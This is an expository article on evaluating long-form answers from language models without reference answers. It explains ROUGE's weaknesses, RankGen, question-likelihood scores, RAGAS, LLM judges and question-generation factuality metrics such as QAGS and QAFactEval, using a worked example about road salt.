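# Evaluating long answers from language models without reference answers

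## What an evaluator can compare a long answer with

Long-form question answering means answering a question with a paragraph or more. Many different explanations would answer "How do jellyfish live without brains?" equally well, whereas "When did Apollo 11 land on the Moon?" needs only a date. Language-model chatbots now write many such long answers, and the people who build or choose the models need to know which answers are good. Asking experts is slow. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) paid specialists to choose the better of two answers, and the specialists reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. So a program usually scores the answers, and in most recent work that program is also a language model. The model that wrote the answer is called the subject model, and the model that scores it is called the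 evaluator model.

The older way to automate evaluation is to measure how closely the subject model's answer matches a reference answer, which is a good answer that someone has written or approved in advance. Reference-free evaluation doesn't use a reference answer, though the evaluator often gets documents or other evidence instead.

Much of the early work used *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of about 270,000 threads from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. Its answers average 130 words, compared with two in the trivia dataset TriviaQA, and almost half of its questions contain "why". In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) found that earlier papers defined long-form questions inconsistently. They proposed a stricter definition, in which a question must express one clear need for information, require several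 sentences of explanation, and be one that facts or reasoning can settle, rather than a matter of advice or taste. Their annotators still agreed only moderately when they applied this definition to harder cases.

Answers from language models have grown longer, and "deep research" systems now search the web and return whole reports. The outputs in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) average more than 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas earlier tests of evaluator models typically used texts of under 500 tokens.

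### An example: salt on the roads

Suppose someone asks why people put salt on roads in winter, and a model answers:

> Salt lowers the freezing point of water. Road salt is usually sodium chloride, and it works at any temperature. It also seasons food.

The answer makes four claims, or short statements that can each be checked separately. The freezing-point and sodium-chloride claims are true. The any-temperature claim is false because even the strongest sodium chloride brine freezes at about −21 °C, and road crews find that salt works too slowly to be useful well above that temperature. The seasoning claim is true but irrelevant to roads. The answer also doesn't explain why people spread salt on roads, because it omits that ice makes them slippery and that melting it restores tyre grip.

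### Why matching a reference answer fails

Matching works well enough for a question with a one-word answer. For longer texts, the standard tool has been ROUGE, a family of measures from research on summaries. ROUGE-N counts the short word sequences that two texts share. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and scales its length by the lengths of the texts. *Abstractive and mixed summarization for long-single documents* (2020) warns that two texts can express the same content with no words in common.

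ROUGE-L can score a wrong answer far above a correct one. If the reference answer to the salt question is "Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so ice melts and tyres grip the road", changing "lowers" to "raises" makes it wrong, but 14 of the 15 words still match in order, for a score of 0.93 out of 1. A correct paraphrase, "Brine stays liquid in cold that would freeze plain water, which keeps the surface from turning slick", scores only 0.125 because the longest series of words it shares with the reference is "water ... the".

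Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) showed in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* that such cases do not average out over thousands of answers on ELI5. Repeating the question five times, with no answer, earned a ROUGE-L of 20.0 out of 100, while two real systems that look up documents before answering scored 16.1 and 18.5 on the same questions. The authors' own system, which had topped the public leaderboard, scored 24.4. The longest human answer to each question, scored against the other human answers, got only 21.2. But human judges who compared the system's answers directly with the human ones preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time, and the rest were ties.

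Reddit users can read the answers already posted and may deliberately say something different, which reduces the overlap between human answers and so lowers the human score. That might explain part of the gap between 21.2 and 24.4, but it doesn't explain why a repeated question scores 20.0. Fan and colleagues had defended ROUGE as useful for ranking related models over a whole dataset, but that defence looks weak when a repeated question can score higher than a working system.

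Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, note that many tasks need several reference answers, because people can word the same information in many ways, and that people must write and check each one. Having several did not solve the problem in the 2021 experiment, where the ELI5 questions had about 12 human answers each. Part of the reason is that much of a long answer is optional. *How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (2022) reports that around half of the sentences in long answers do something other than answer the question directly, such as give an example or background. Two good writers will choose different examples, and one of them will get a lower overlap score as a result.

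Newer measures such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of words computed by a language model, so a synonym can count as a near match. They agree with human judgement somewhat better than overlap measures do. On pairs of one human and one model answer from the 2021 experiment, Xu and colleagues found that ROUGE gave the higher score to the answer people preferred only 43% of the time and BERTScore 46%, both below the 50% expected from chance. In *Lexara-RF* (2026), which covers assistants that answer questions about data and charts, the correlation with human judgement was 0.18 for BLEU (another overlap measure), 0.24 for ROUGE-L and 0.46 for BERTScore, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

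### What the evaluator reads in place of a reference

Ito and colleagues use the word "context" for everything a scoring method takes in besides the answer and any reference. Some methods have no context at all and score the answer alone, which is enough to catch clumsy or repetitive prose and little else. Four methods with more to go on show the range:

- RankGen, by Krishna, Chang and colleagues (2022), scores how well one passage follows on from another, so it can score an answer as the continuation of a question.
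- Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, generate questions from a text and check whether a source document gives the same answers.
- For questions that people dispute, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DEBATEQA*, compare the answer with several partial answers, each of which takes a single point of view.
- Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, split a text into claims and count those that a knowledge source supports. A knowledge source is the body of text that decides whether a claim counts as supported; theirs was Wikipedia.

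| Method | What the evaluator reads | What must exist beforehand | What the score is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankGen | question and answer | nothing | fit between question and answer |
| QAFactEval | answer and documents | the documents | agreement with the documents |
| DebateQA | answer and several one-sided partial answers | partial answers to that very question | range of viewpoints |
| FActScore | answer and knowledge source | the knowledge source | share of claims supported |

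People have called all four "reference-free", but only RankGen works from the question and the answer alone. QAFactEval does not take the user's question as an input because Fabbri and his co-authors designed it for summarization, where there is no user's question. An answer about the wrong topic can therefore score well if the documents support it. For example, the seasoning claim would pass if one of the documents were a page about cooking.

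DebateQA is close to the other end. It collected 2,941 disputed questions, had GPT-4 draft the partial answers from web documents, and had three annotators check them, which led to the removal of 767. These texts are reference answers in most respects, except that each question has several and each is deliberately incomplete. Even FActScore comes close to using reference answers. Wikipedia existed before the test, but Min and her co-authors asked models for biographies, and a person's Wikipedia page is close to a reference answer to "Tell me a bio of" that person. They say that a system that copied the right page should get a perfect score.

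Evaluator models that grade whole reports vary in the same way. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, the evaluator may get a rubric (a list of criteria), reference material, or both. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, study a benchmark in which language models list the points that a correct answer to each question must include. Together, these points are roughly a reference answer that no human wrote. Readers can therefore learn little about a method from the term "reference-free" alone, and more from the third column of the table.

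Scoring without a reference also has a weakness, which Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) describe in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*. A scorer that reads only the input and the output is in effect a second text generator, because one could search for the output it scores highest and submit that. They did this with a translation metric. One German sentence said that a man was not ill but just had a mighty *Kater*, a word that means both "hangover" and "tomcat". The metric gave the human translation −1.6 and gave a better score, −0.4, to a translation saying that the man "has only one powerful cat". They conclude that such metrics favour models similar to the one inside the metric, and that researchers should use them for diagnosis and not to measure progress. Their experiments covered translation and summaries, not long answers to questions. A knowledge source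 probably reduces the problem, because it adds information that neither model produced, but there will still be some answer that gets the top score without being the best.

### Five qualities that a score might measure

Question relevance is how well an answer addresses what the person asked, whether or not it is true. The any-temperature claim is relevant but false, while the seasoning claim is true but irrelevant. Hwang and colleagues describe one way to measure relevance, as the fraction of a report's paragraphs that directly address the question. The benchmark includes this measure because deep-research systems went off topic more often than they made things up.

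A text is faithful to a source document if it says only what the document supports, so a faithful text can still be false. For example, if the document wrongly says that salt melts ice in any weather, an answer that says salt melts ice at any temperature is faithful to it.

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that the knowledge source supports:

$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims in the answer}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

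With a good encyclopedia as the knowledge source, the salt answer scores 3/4. If the evaluator first discards the seasoning claim as irrelevant, the score falls to 2/3, so removing a flaw from the answer lowers its score. Precision also does not penalize omissions. A model that wrote only "Salt lowers the freezing point of water" would score a perfect 1, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts.

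Factual recall is the share of the needed facts that an answer includes. If a good answer to the salt question needs two facts, that ice makes roads slippery and that salt lowers the freezing point, the example includes one of them and its recall is 1/2. Another evaluator might also require the fact that salt fails in severe cold, which would lower recall to 1/3. An evaluator can measure precision with only the answer and a knowledge source, but to measure recall they must also decide which facts belong in the answer, which is much of the work of writing a reference.

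Completeness is a looser version of recall. Xu, Song and colleagues describe an answer as complete if it addresses all aspects of the question or gives all the information needed to clarify it. A judge can call an answer incomplete without a list of facts to check it against.

### Entailment and perplexity

Many of these methods rest on one of two calculations. Entailment is the relation between two texts when the first implies the second. A model trained to detect it gives each pair of texts three scores, for support, contradiction and neither. Fabbri and colleagues offer a toy case. The document reads "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." and the summary reads "The Knicks beat the Bucks." Against the first sentence the summary gets 0.90 for contradiction and 0.03 for support. Against the second it gets 0.90 for neither and 0.08 for support. The metric keeps the highest support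 score it finds in the document, here 0.08, and so correctly marks the summary as unsupported. (The 0.08 comes from the sentence about the fans, which has no bearing on who lost.)

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, one token at a time. For a text $Y$ of $N$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$ that follows some other text $X$, it is

$$\text{PPL}(Y \mid X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y_i \mid X, y_{<i})\right)$$

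where $P(y_i \mid X, y_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to the next token, given $X$ and the tokens so far. If every token had a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2; at 1/10 each it would be 10. Lower means more predictable. DebateQA uses this by asking how predictable each partial answer becomes once the evaluator model has read the subject model's answer. Predictable text need not be good text, though. When Xu, Song and their co-authors used the perplexity of GPT-2, a 2019 model, to choose between human and model answers from the 2021 ELI5 experiment, it agreed with people 28% of the time, far below chance.

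### How researchers test a metric

A metric also needs testing, normally against human judgements, and papers report the result in three main ways.

Accuracy on pairs is the simplest measure of a metric. People choose the better of two answers to the same question, and the researcher counts how often the metric gives that answer the higher score. Guessing yields 50%. The highest realistic score is well below 100% because people disagree. In the expert comparisons by Xu, Song and colleagues, two experts made the same choice about 80% of the time.

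Balanced accuracy suits yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether a summary is consistent with its document. The researcher picks a cut-off score, calculates accuracy separately for the consistent and inconsistent texts, and averages the two. One group is often much larger, and averaging keeps it from dominating the result. If 90 of 100 summaries are consistent, a metric that labels them all consistent has a plain accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing. QAFactEval's balanced accuracy averaged 77.8% across six datasets of summaries.

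Correlation measures how closely scores rise and fall with human ratings, and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. Pearson's version measures how well a straight line describes the relation between the two sets of numbers, while Spearman's and Kendall's compare only their order. The result depends on the dataset as well as the metric. For example, QAFactEval's Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.61 on one collection of summaries and 0.29 on another. The result also depends on whether each point is a single answer (instance level) or a system's average over many answers (system level), where errors on single answers can cancel out. When Hwang and colleagues compared benchmark scores with expert rankings of reports from six systems, the correlation was moderate to strong for systems but 0.25 for single reports.

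## Scoring how well an answer fits the question

RankGen needs only the question and the answer. Krishna and colleagues originally built it to improve stories and encyclopedia text from the language models of 2022, which often drifted off the subject or repeated themselves. A language model wrote 20 continuations of a passage, RankGen scored each one, and the program kept the best. Picking the continuation that best follows a passage looks a lot like picking the answer that best fits a question, and a year later Xu and colleagues tried using RankGen to pick answers.

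### How RankGen works

RankGen is an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers). Its largest version has 1.2 billion parameters. To score a continuation, the program adds one marker to the opening passage, or prefix, and a different marker to the continuation. The encoder then turns each text separately into a vector of the same length. The score is the dot product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying the two numbers at each position and adding up the results. A higher score means a better fit.

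These dot products mean nothing until someone trains the encoder. Krishna and colleagues used contrastive learning, in which the encoder receives a prefix, the text that really follows it, and many wrong continuations, known as negatives. A formula converts the dot products into a probability for the true continuation:

$$P(c \mid p) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{c}}}{e^{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{c}} + \sum_{n} e^{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{n}}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log P(c \mid p)$$

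Here $\mathbf{p}$, $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{n}$ are the vectors of the prefix, the true continuation and a negative, and training adjusts the encoder to reduce the loss. Suppose the true continuation has a dot product of 3 with the prefix, and two negatives have 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probability is 20.1/23.8 = 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If the first negative also had a dot product of 3, the probability would drop to 0.49 and the loss would rise to 0.72. Training would then push that negative's vector away from the prefix's.

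Adding 10 to all three dot products would leave the probability at 0.84, so training does not give a score of 3 a fixed meaning on its own. RankGen can rank several answers to one question, but its scores don't measure quality on an absolute scale and are not comparable across questions.

In the real training runs, each prefix had about 3,000 negatives. Roughly half were other passages from the same document. These are fluent and often mention the same people or topics as the prefix, so the encoder has to learn what makes one passage follow from another to pick out the true continuation. The other half were continuations that Google's T5 language model wrote for the prefixes in the batch. These mostly stay on the subject but contain repetition and invented details, so the encoder learns to score human text above text with those faults.

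Krishna and colleagues also trained versions of RankGen on books alone, each with only one kind of negative. The version trained with same-document passages chose the true continuation over a similar passage from the same book 77% of the time, and human text over machine text 65% of the time. For the version trained with machine-written negatives, the figures were 53% and 92%. So RankGen learned about relevance mainly from the same-document passages. The machine-written negatives mostly trained it to detect machine text, which is a questionable part of a relevance score when a model wrote every answer.

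The table shows the percentage of cases in which each scorer chose the true continuation over a single wrong one. The "similar" passages are ones that a RankGen model had mistakenly scored highly, which biases that test against RankGen.

| Scorer | Random passage, books | Random passage, Wikipedia | Similar passage, books | Similar passage, Wikipedia | Machine-written, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
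| GPT-2 XL perplexity | 72.9 | 63.3 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| GPT-3 perplexity | 77.3 | 67.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | not tested |
| RankGen (trained on books, both kinds of negative) | 99.1 | 92.3 | 78.0 | 71.4 | 83.5 |
| Humans | 94.5 | 91.0 | 82.0 | 90.5 | not tested |

RankGen did slightly better than people on random passages and much worse on similar passages from Wikipedia. Perplexity did poorly throughout. It was far worse than guessing against machine-written text, because machine text is more predictable to language models than human text, and their own text is the most predictable. When GPT-2 XL had written the wrong continuation, its perplexity was lower for the human one in only 1.7% of cases for books and 4.6% for Wikipedia. The same effect probably explains why GPT-2's perplexity did so badly at choosing between human and model answers to ELI5 questions.

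Some evidence also suggests that RankGen's scores track what people consider relevant. English teachers and writers compared text that RankGen helped select with text from ordinary sampling, and preferred the RankGen text 74.5% of the time. In 81% of their explanations for preferring it, they mentioned how the continuation related to the prefix, most often saying that it was more relevant to the topic.

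### Why a question is an unusual prefix

Krishna and colleagues warned that their findings might not carry over to long-form question answering, and length is one reason to take the warning seriously. They trained RankGen on prefixes of 256 words and continuations of 10 to 128 words. The median question in the expert comparisons by Xu and colleagues had only 27.5 words, and "Why do people put salt on roads in winter?" has nine. The median answer in those comparisons had 75 words, which is within RankGen's range, but a modern research report of several thousand words is far too long.

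RankGen's advantage over perplexity seems to shrink on short texts. In one test, models had to identify the true opening of a book's next chapter, given about 240 tokens from the end of the previous one. A RankGen model trained on four kinds of text got 59% right, and the best language model tested got 29%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge with prefixes of about 40 tokens, the same RankGen model got 46%, the similar-sized GPT-2 XL got 48%, and the much larger GPT-3 got 79%. But reranking with RankGen improved generated text even when the researchers varied the prefix length, so it can still help when prefixes are short.

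The training text is also a problem because it came from books, Wikipedia, news and web pages, where an explanation of several sentences usually doesn't follow a question. In a novel, for example, the next line of dialogue is more likely to follow.

RankGen also has no source of facts to check an answer against, though it may have learned a few signs of invention because some machine-written negatives contain invented details. "Salt works at any temperature" and "salt works poorly in severe cold" would both fit the road-salt question, and nothing in the calculation makes the true sentence score higher. The irrelevant claim, "It also seasons food", takes up four of the answer's 23 words. The encoder turns the whole answer into one vector, so the claim might lower the score a little, but the score wouldn't show which sentence was responsible.

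When Xu and colleagues applied RankGen to answers, its choices matched people's overall preferences only 52% to 63% of the time, depending on the dataset. (They report using an encoder with 11 billion parameters, although the RankGen paper lists nothing larger than 1.2 billion, so it isn't clear which version they ran.)

### Working back from the answer to the question

Instead of asking how well the answer follows the question, an evaluator can ask how easily someone could guess the question from the answer. An experiment in the RankGen paper helps to explain why this reversal might work. The task was to find the true continuation of a book passage among ten wrong ones, and GPT-2 medium's average log probability for each continuation picked the right one 25.5% of the time. Dividing the probability of the continuation given the prefix by its probability without the prefix raised that to 62.3%.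 The division removes the reward for text that is predictable in any setting. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})}{P(\text{answer})} = \frac{P(\text{question} \mid \text{answer})}{P(\text{question})}$$

$P(\text{question})$ is constant across answers to the same question, so ranking them by the corrected score is the same as ranking them by how probable they make the question. This identity holds only approximately for real language models, but it is a reason to prefer scoring the probability of the question given the answer.

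The score built on this idea, question likelihood, comes from document search. Sachan, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Passage Retrieval with Zero-Shot Question Generation*, used a language model to reorder search results by the probability of the query given each passage. They point out that the model has to account for every token of the question. Unlike RankGen, it also has both texts available while it calculates, so it can relate individual words in one to words in the other. Xu and colleagues adapted the method to answers. They took T0, a model trained to follow instructions, gave it the answer followed by "Which question does this passage answer?", and averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in the real question:

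$$\text{score}(q, a) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t} \log P(q_t \mid q_{<t}, a)$$

The score is the negative logarithm of the question's perplexity given the answer. The road-salt answer would score fairly well because it makes "salt" and "roads" easy to predict, and its mention of freezing makes "winter" more likely. The seasoning claim would probably lower the score slightly because it makes broader questions, such as "What is salt used for?", more likely.

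However, an answer could score well on question likelihood just by restating the question. "People put salt on roads in winter" makes nearly every word of the question predictable without explaining anything, so it could beat an answer that goes straight to the explanation in its own words.

BARTScore, by Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), is a more general version of the same calculation. It adds up the log probabilities that BART, a model that converts one text into another, gives to each token of a text $y$ after taking in a text $x$:

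$$\text{BARTScore} = \sum_{t} \omega_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The weights $\omega_t$ could emphasize important words, but none of the weightings that Yuan and colleagues tried beat treating all words equally. The choice of $x$ and $y$ determines what the score measures. When $x$ is a source document and $y$ is its summary, the score is meant to measure whether the summary is factual and relevant. When $x$ is a reference text and $y$ is the generated text, the score is closer to precision, and swapping the two makes it closer to recall.

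Yuan and colleagues define "relevance" as how consistent a text is with its source, but the word has a different meaning here because a question is not a source in that sense. Xu and colleagues use BARTScore, among other methods, to estimate the probability of the question given the answer, which treats the question as something like a summary of the answer. The BART model they used had learned to summarize news articles, whose summaries are rarely questions. Such scores can also depend on incidental wording. For example, adding the phrase "such as" to translations from German raised BARTScore's correlation with human ratings by three percentage points.

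### Generating questions and comparing them

Question likelihood requires access to a model's token probabilities, which companies often don't provide. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, avoided this by having a language model write the questions out. They designed their measures, known as RAGAS, for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and then writes an answer based on them. To measure what they call answer relevance, the evaluator gives a model the answer alone and asks it to generate a question for it. It does this $n$ times, converts the generated questions and the original into vectors, and averages the similarities:

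$$\text{AR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{sim}(q, q_i)$$

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is their dot product after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Es and colleagues intend the measure to penalize answers that are incomplete or contain redundant material, regardless of whether they are true. If an answer covers only part of a question, the generated questions should be narrower than the original, and if it includes off-topic material, they should be broader. For the road-salt answer, a model might generate "How does salt affect the freezing point of water?", "What is road salt and what does it do?" and "What are some uses of salt?". With invented similarities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, the answer would score 0.70. Without the seasoning claim, the last question might become "How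 does road salt work?", and a similarity of 0.8 for that question would raise the score to 0.77. Correcting the false claim about temperature would probably change the score very little, since the generated questions would be much the same.

RAGAS is still in use. For example, *ragR* (2026), an R package, includes answer relevance among its four core measures. A mean cosine between −1 and 1 is hard to interpret as a grade, so the package's developers convert it to a three-point scale before comparing it with human ratings.

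Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *SCORE*, tried to stop answers from scoring well by repeating the question's vocabulary. Their 1,412 questions concern natural hazards, such as what a hurricane might do to the electrical grid in Miami. If an answer keeps mentioning hurricanes and grids, the questions generated from it will too, whether or not it says anything useful. So they have a language model replace such terms with placeholders, for example INFRASTRUCTURE for "electrical grid", and generate five questions from the masked answer. This reduces the reward for shared terms, but it wouldn't necessarily catch a bare restatement, because a masked sentence like "People put SUBSTANCE on SURFACE in SEASON" still has the structure of the question it restates.

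The results also depended on which model did the evaluating. With GPT-4o as evaluator, answers by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 scored almost the same for relevance, at 0.69 and 0.68. With the small open model Qwen3-8B as evaluator, they scored 0.73 and 0.83. A developer comparing the two would have seen either a tie or a clear win for Gemini, depending on a seemingly technical choice of evaluator. Shomee and her co-authors add that a relevant answer need not be a good one. GPT-4o's answers contained more specific details, while Gemini's changed less when the researchers altered the hazard or the place in the question, which suggests they were more generic.

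### Finding the irrelevant sentence

A single score for the whole answer doesn't reveal that the seasoning claim is the problem. SCORE includes a second measure that can. It uses a reranker, a model from document search that takes in a question and a text together and outputs a relevance score $R$. The evaluator scores the full answer $a$, deletes one segment (a paragraph or bullet point), and scores what is left, $a_{-i}$:

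$$\Delta_i = R(q, a) - R(q, a_{-i})$$

A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the segment made the answer more relevant, and a negative one means that the answer was better without it. With each sentence of the road-salt answer as a segment, the results might look like this (the scores are invented):

| Deleted sentence | Score of what is left | $\Delta_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.0 | – |
| "Salt lowers the freezing point of water." | 3.5 | 2.5 |
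| "Road salt is usually sodium chloride, and it works at any temperature." | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| "It also seasons food." | 6.3 | −0.3 |

The seasoning sentence stands out. The sentence with the false claim gets a positive value because it is on topic. Deleting sentences can't reveal omissions, so the table doesn't show that the answer never mentions slippery roads. The method would also undervalue a point that the answer makes twice, because deleting either version leaves the other.

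Shomee and colleagues used these values to put the most relevant points first, which changed the order in about 99% of answers. Shuffling five points at random would also change their order 119 times out of 120, so the high rate doesn't support the paper's interpretation that the reranker reweights the points in a meaningful way.

### Asking a language model to judge

An evaluator can now ask a language model directly whether an answer addresses the question, which makes all of these methods look roundabout. This direct approach didn't look promising in 2023, when Es and colleagues tested it with ChatGPT on 50 questions, each with a normal answer and a deliberately incomplete one. RAGAS matched human judgments of which answer was more relevant 78% of the time, compared with 52% when ChatGPT graded each answer from 0 to 10 and 40% when it chose between the two. The researchers broke ties between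 grades at random, which would have pulled the 52% towards chance.

LLM judges, language models prompted to grade an answer or choose between two, overtook the older scores as the models improved. *ARES* (2023) introduced judge models tailored to particular qualities and reported that they were 14.4 percentage points more accurate than RAGAS on answer relevance. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 with only a written prompt. They like this approach because it needs little human work and the judge explains its verdicts. An LLM judge is also easy to change, since redefining relevance takes only a sentence in the prompt, whereas training one of the largest RankGen models took two days on 128 of Google's AI chips.

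Zheng and colleagues' prompt for grading a single answer became a common pattern. It tells the model to act as an impartial judge and consider the answer's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model is to give a short explanation first, then a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format that a program can extract. The question and answer come at the end of the prompt, with labels marking where the answer starts and ends.

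A grade from this prompt combines relevance with five other considerations, and the judge decides how to weigh them. For the road-salt answer, the false temperature claim and the irrelevant seasoning claim could both lower the grade, and the number alone wouldn't show how much each one did. To measure question relevance, the prompt has to define it and exclude the other considerations, for example: "Rate from 1 to 5 how directly the answer addresses the question. Ignore whether its statements are true. Take off marks for sentences that do not help to answer the question, and for parts of the question that it leaves unanswered." A judge that followed these instructions would object to the seasoning claim and to the missing point about slippery roads. Because those are different faults, the judge's explanation is worth keeping along with the score.

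Some evaluators calculate a finer grade from the judge's token probabilities. If the judge gives a probability of 0.1 to a grade of 4, 0.6 to a grade of 5 and 0.3 to a grade of 6, the weighted average is 5.2. This can separate two answers that would both have received a 5.

### Single grades and pairwise choice

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In their pairwise prompt, Zheng and colleagues list the same six considerations and tell the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Such instructions don't reliably work, so the researchers also run each comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

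Pairwise choice is better suited to small differences. A judge might give the road-salt answer 7 out of 10 both with and without the seasoning claim, but when it compares the two versions side by side, that claim is the only difference to judge. Zheng and colleagues also expected single grades to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes.

The disadvantage of pairwise comparison is that the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models. Comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons per question for 10 models and 1,225 for 50. Judging each pair in both orders doubles these numbers. *SCAN* (2025) accepts that pairwise choice is usually more reliable but rejects it for this reason.

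Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, dispute that pairwise choice is more reliable than single grades. They took the answer that a judge had ranked lower, had another model rewrite it in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing its facts, and asked the judge again. The verdict flipped in about 35% of cases with pairwise choice and 9% with single grades. They also gave judges pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. The judges gave both answers the same grade in 85% to 93% of these pairs when grading them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly.

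Part of this stability could come from single grades being coarser, since a judge that gives most answers the same grade will rarely change it. Tripathi and colleagues partly address this concern. When one answer followed the formatting instructions and the other broke them, single grades still identified the better one, even after the worse answer was made to sound more assertive. But a program can check whether an answer has three paragraphs, and a broken instruction is easier to notice than one stray sentence about seasoning. The four judges they tested were also all open models with at most 72 billion parameters, not the strongest judges of the time.

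Pairwise choices and single scores are both still in use. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes pairwise choice as central to collecting preferences for training, and single scores as more important where the number itself matters, as in grading students' work. A judge that grades one answer at a time can also compare two answers, since the one with the higher grade is preferred. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tests judges this way, and its test data include the long-form answers that Xu and colleagues collected.

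## Checking an answer by generating questions from it

The relevance measures above can't detect that the claim "it works at any temperature" is false for road salt, because they have no document to check it against. If the evaluator has one, generated questions can help check the claim. From the claim, a model might generate "At what temperatures does road salt work?". A question-answering model, which looks for the answer to a question in a given text, might then find "above about −10 °C" in a handbook for road crews. That differs from the claim's "at any temperature", so the handbook doesn't support the claim.

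Researchers developed this approach around 2020 to check summaries of news articles, where the article itself is the source document.

### QAGS, FEQA and QuestEval

If a summary is faithful to its source, questions generated from the summary should get the same answers from both texts. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, turned this idea into a metric, QAGS:

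$$\text{consistency} = \mathbb{E}_{Q \sim p(Q \mid Y)}\big[D\big(p(A \mid Q, X),\, p(A \mid Q, Y)\big)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the source, $Y$ is the summary, $Q$ is a question that a model generates from the summary, and $D$ measures the similarity between the answers $A$ from the two texts. Nobody can average over every possible question, so QAGS generates 100 candidates, filters out poor ones and keeps the 20 most probable.

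In one example from the QAGS paper, the summary of an article about a knife attack in London got the attacker's first name wrong and moved the attack to a university building in Cambridge. It also said he had a fire extinguisher, which a bystander had actually used against him. The questions "What is the attacker's name?" and "Where did the attack take place?" got different answers from the article and the summary. For "What did the attacker have?", the article's answer was "a large knife" and the summary's was "a knife and a fire extinguisher". To compare two answers, QAGS calculates the share of each answer's words that appear in the other, then takes the harmonic mean of the two shares, called F1. Ignoring "a", the shares here are 1/2 and 1/4, so the F1 is 1/3.

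On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, QAGS correlated at 0.55 with human judgements of consistency, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap measure. On XSum, a set of one-sentence BBC summaries that reuse little of the article's wording, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.13.

FEQA, by Durmus, He and Diab (2020), is slightly simpler. It hides a phrase in the summary, treats that phrase as the correct answer, and has a model turn the rest of the sentence into a question. A model then answers the question from the source alone. In one of the paper's examples, an article said that the world's oldest person had died and that she was born on March 5, 1898, and a summary said she "died on March 5, 1898". A word-overlap measure would rate this summary highly because every word of it occurs in the article, but a model asked when she died should not find that date in the article as the answer.

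Both metrics measure something like factual precision. Wang and colleagues point out that a copy of the whole source would get a perfect score, and that QAGS does not measure factual recall. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, therefore added questions in the other direction. The precision half of QuestEval works much like FEQA. The recall half generates questions from the source $D$ and checks whether the summary $S$ answers them:

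$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_q W(q, D)\,\big(1 - P(\text{unanswerable} \mid S, q)\big)}{\sum_q W(q, D)}$$

$W$ is the importance of a question. Suppose the source yields three questions, weighted 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the summary clearly answers only the first and third. Recall is then 1.0/1.6, or about 0.63. The weights come from a model that has learned which questions human-written summaries tend to answer, so the metric needs reference summaries for training but not for scoring. Recall gives credit for any answer, even a wrong one.

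The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision alone correlated at 0.47 with human ratings of consistency and at 0.22 with ratings of whether the summary covered the important information. The corresponding correlations were 0.31 and 0.38 for recall alone, and 0.42 and 0.39 for the harmonic mean. Precision alone is therefore the better score for someone who cares only about consistency.

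### QAFactEval, stage by stage

Fabbri and colleagues also worked from the summary to the source, and they tested alternatives for each component. The best combination became QAFactEval:

1. A parser selects the noun phrases in the summary.
2. A BART model generates a question for each phrase, with that phrase as the intended answer.
3. A question-answering model tries to answer each question from the summary itself. The evaluator discards the question if the model finds no answer, or if its answer has an F1 below 0.60 with the selected phrase.
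4. The question-answering model looks for answers to the remaining questions in the source.
5. A question that the source can't answer scores 0.
6. For the other questions, another model scores how well the source's answer matches the selected phrase. It learned to do this from 40,000 human judgements of answers.
7. The average over all the remaining questions is the summary's score.

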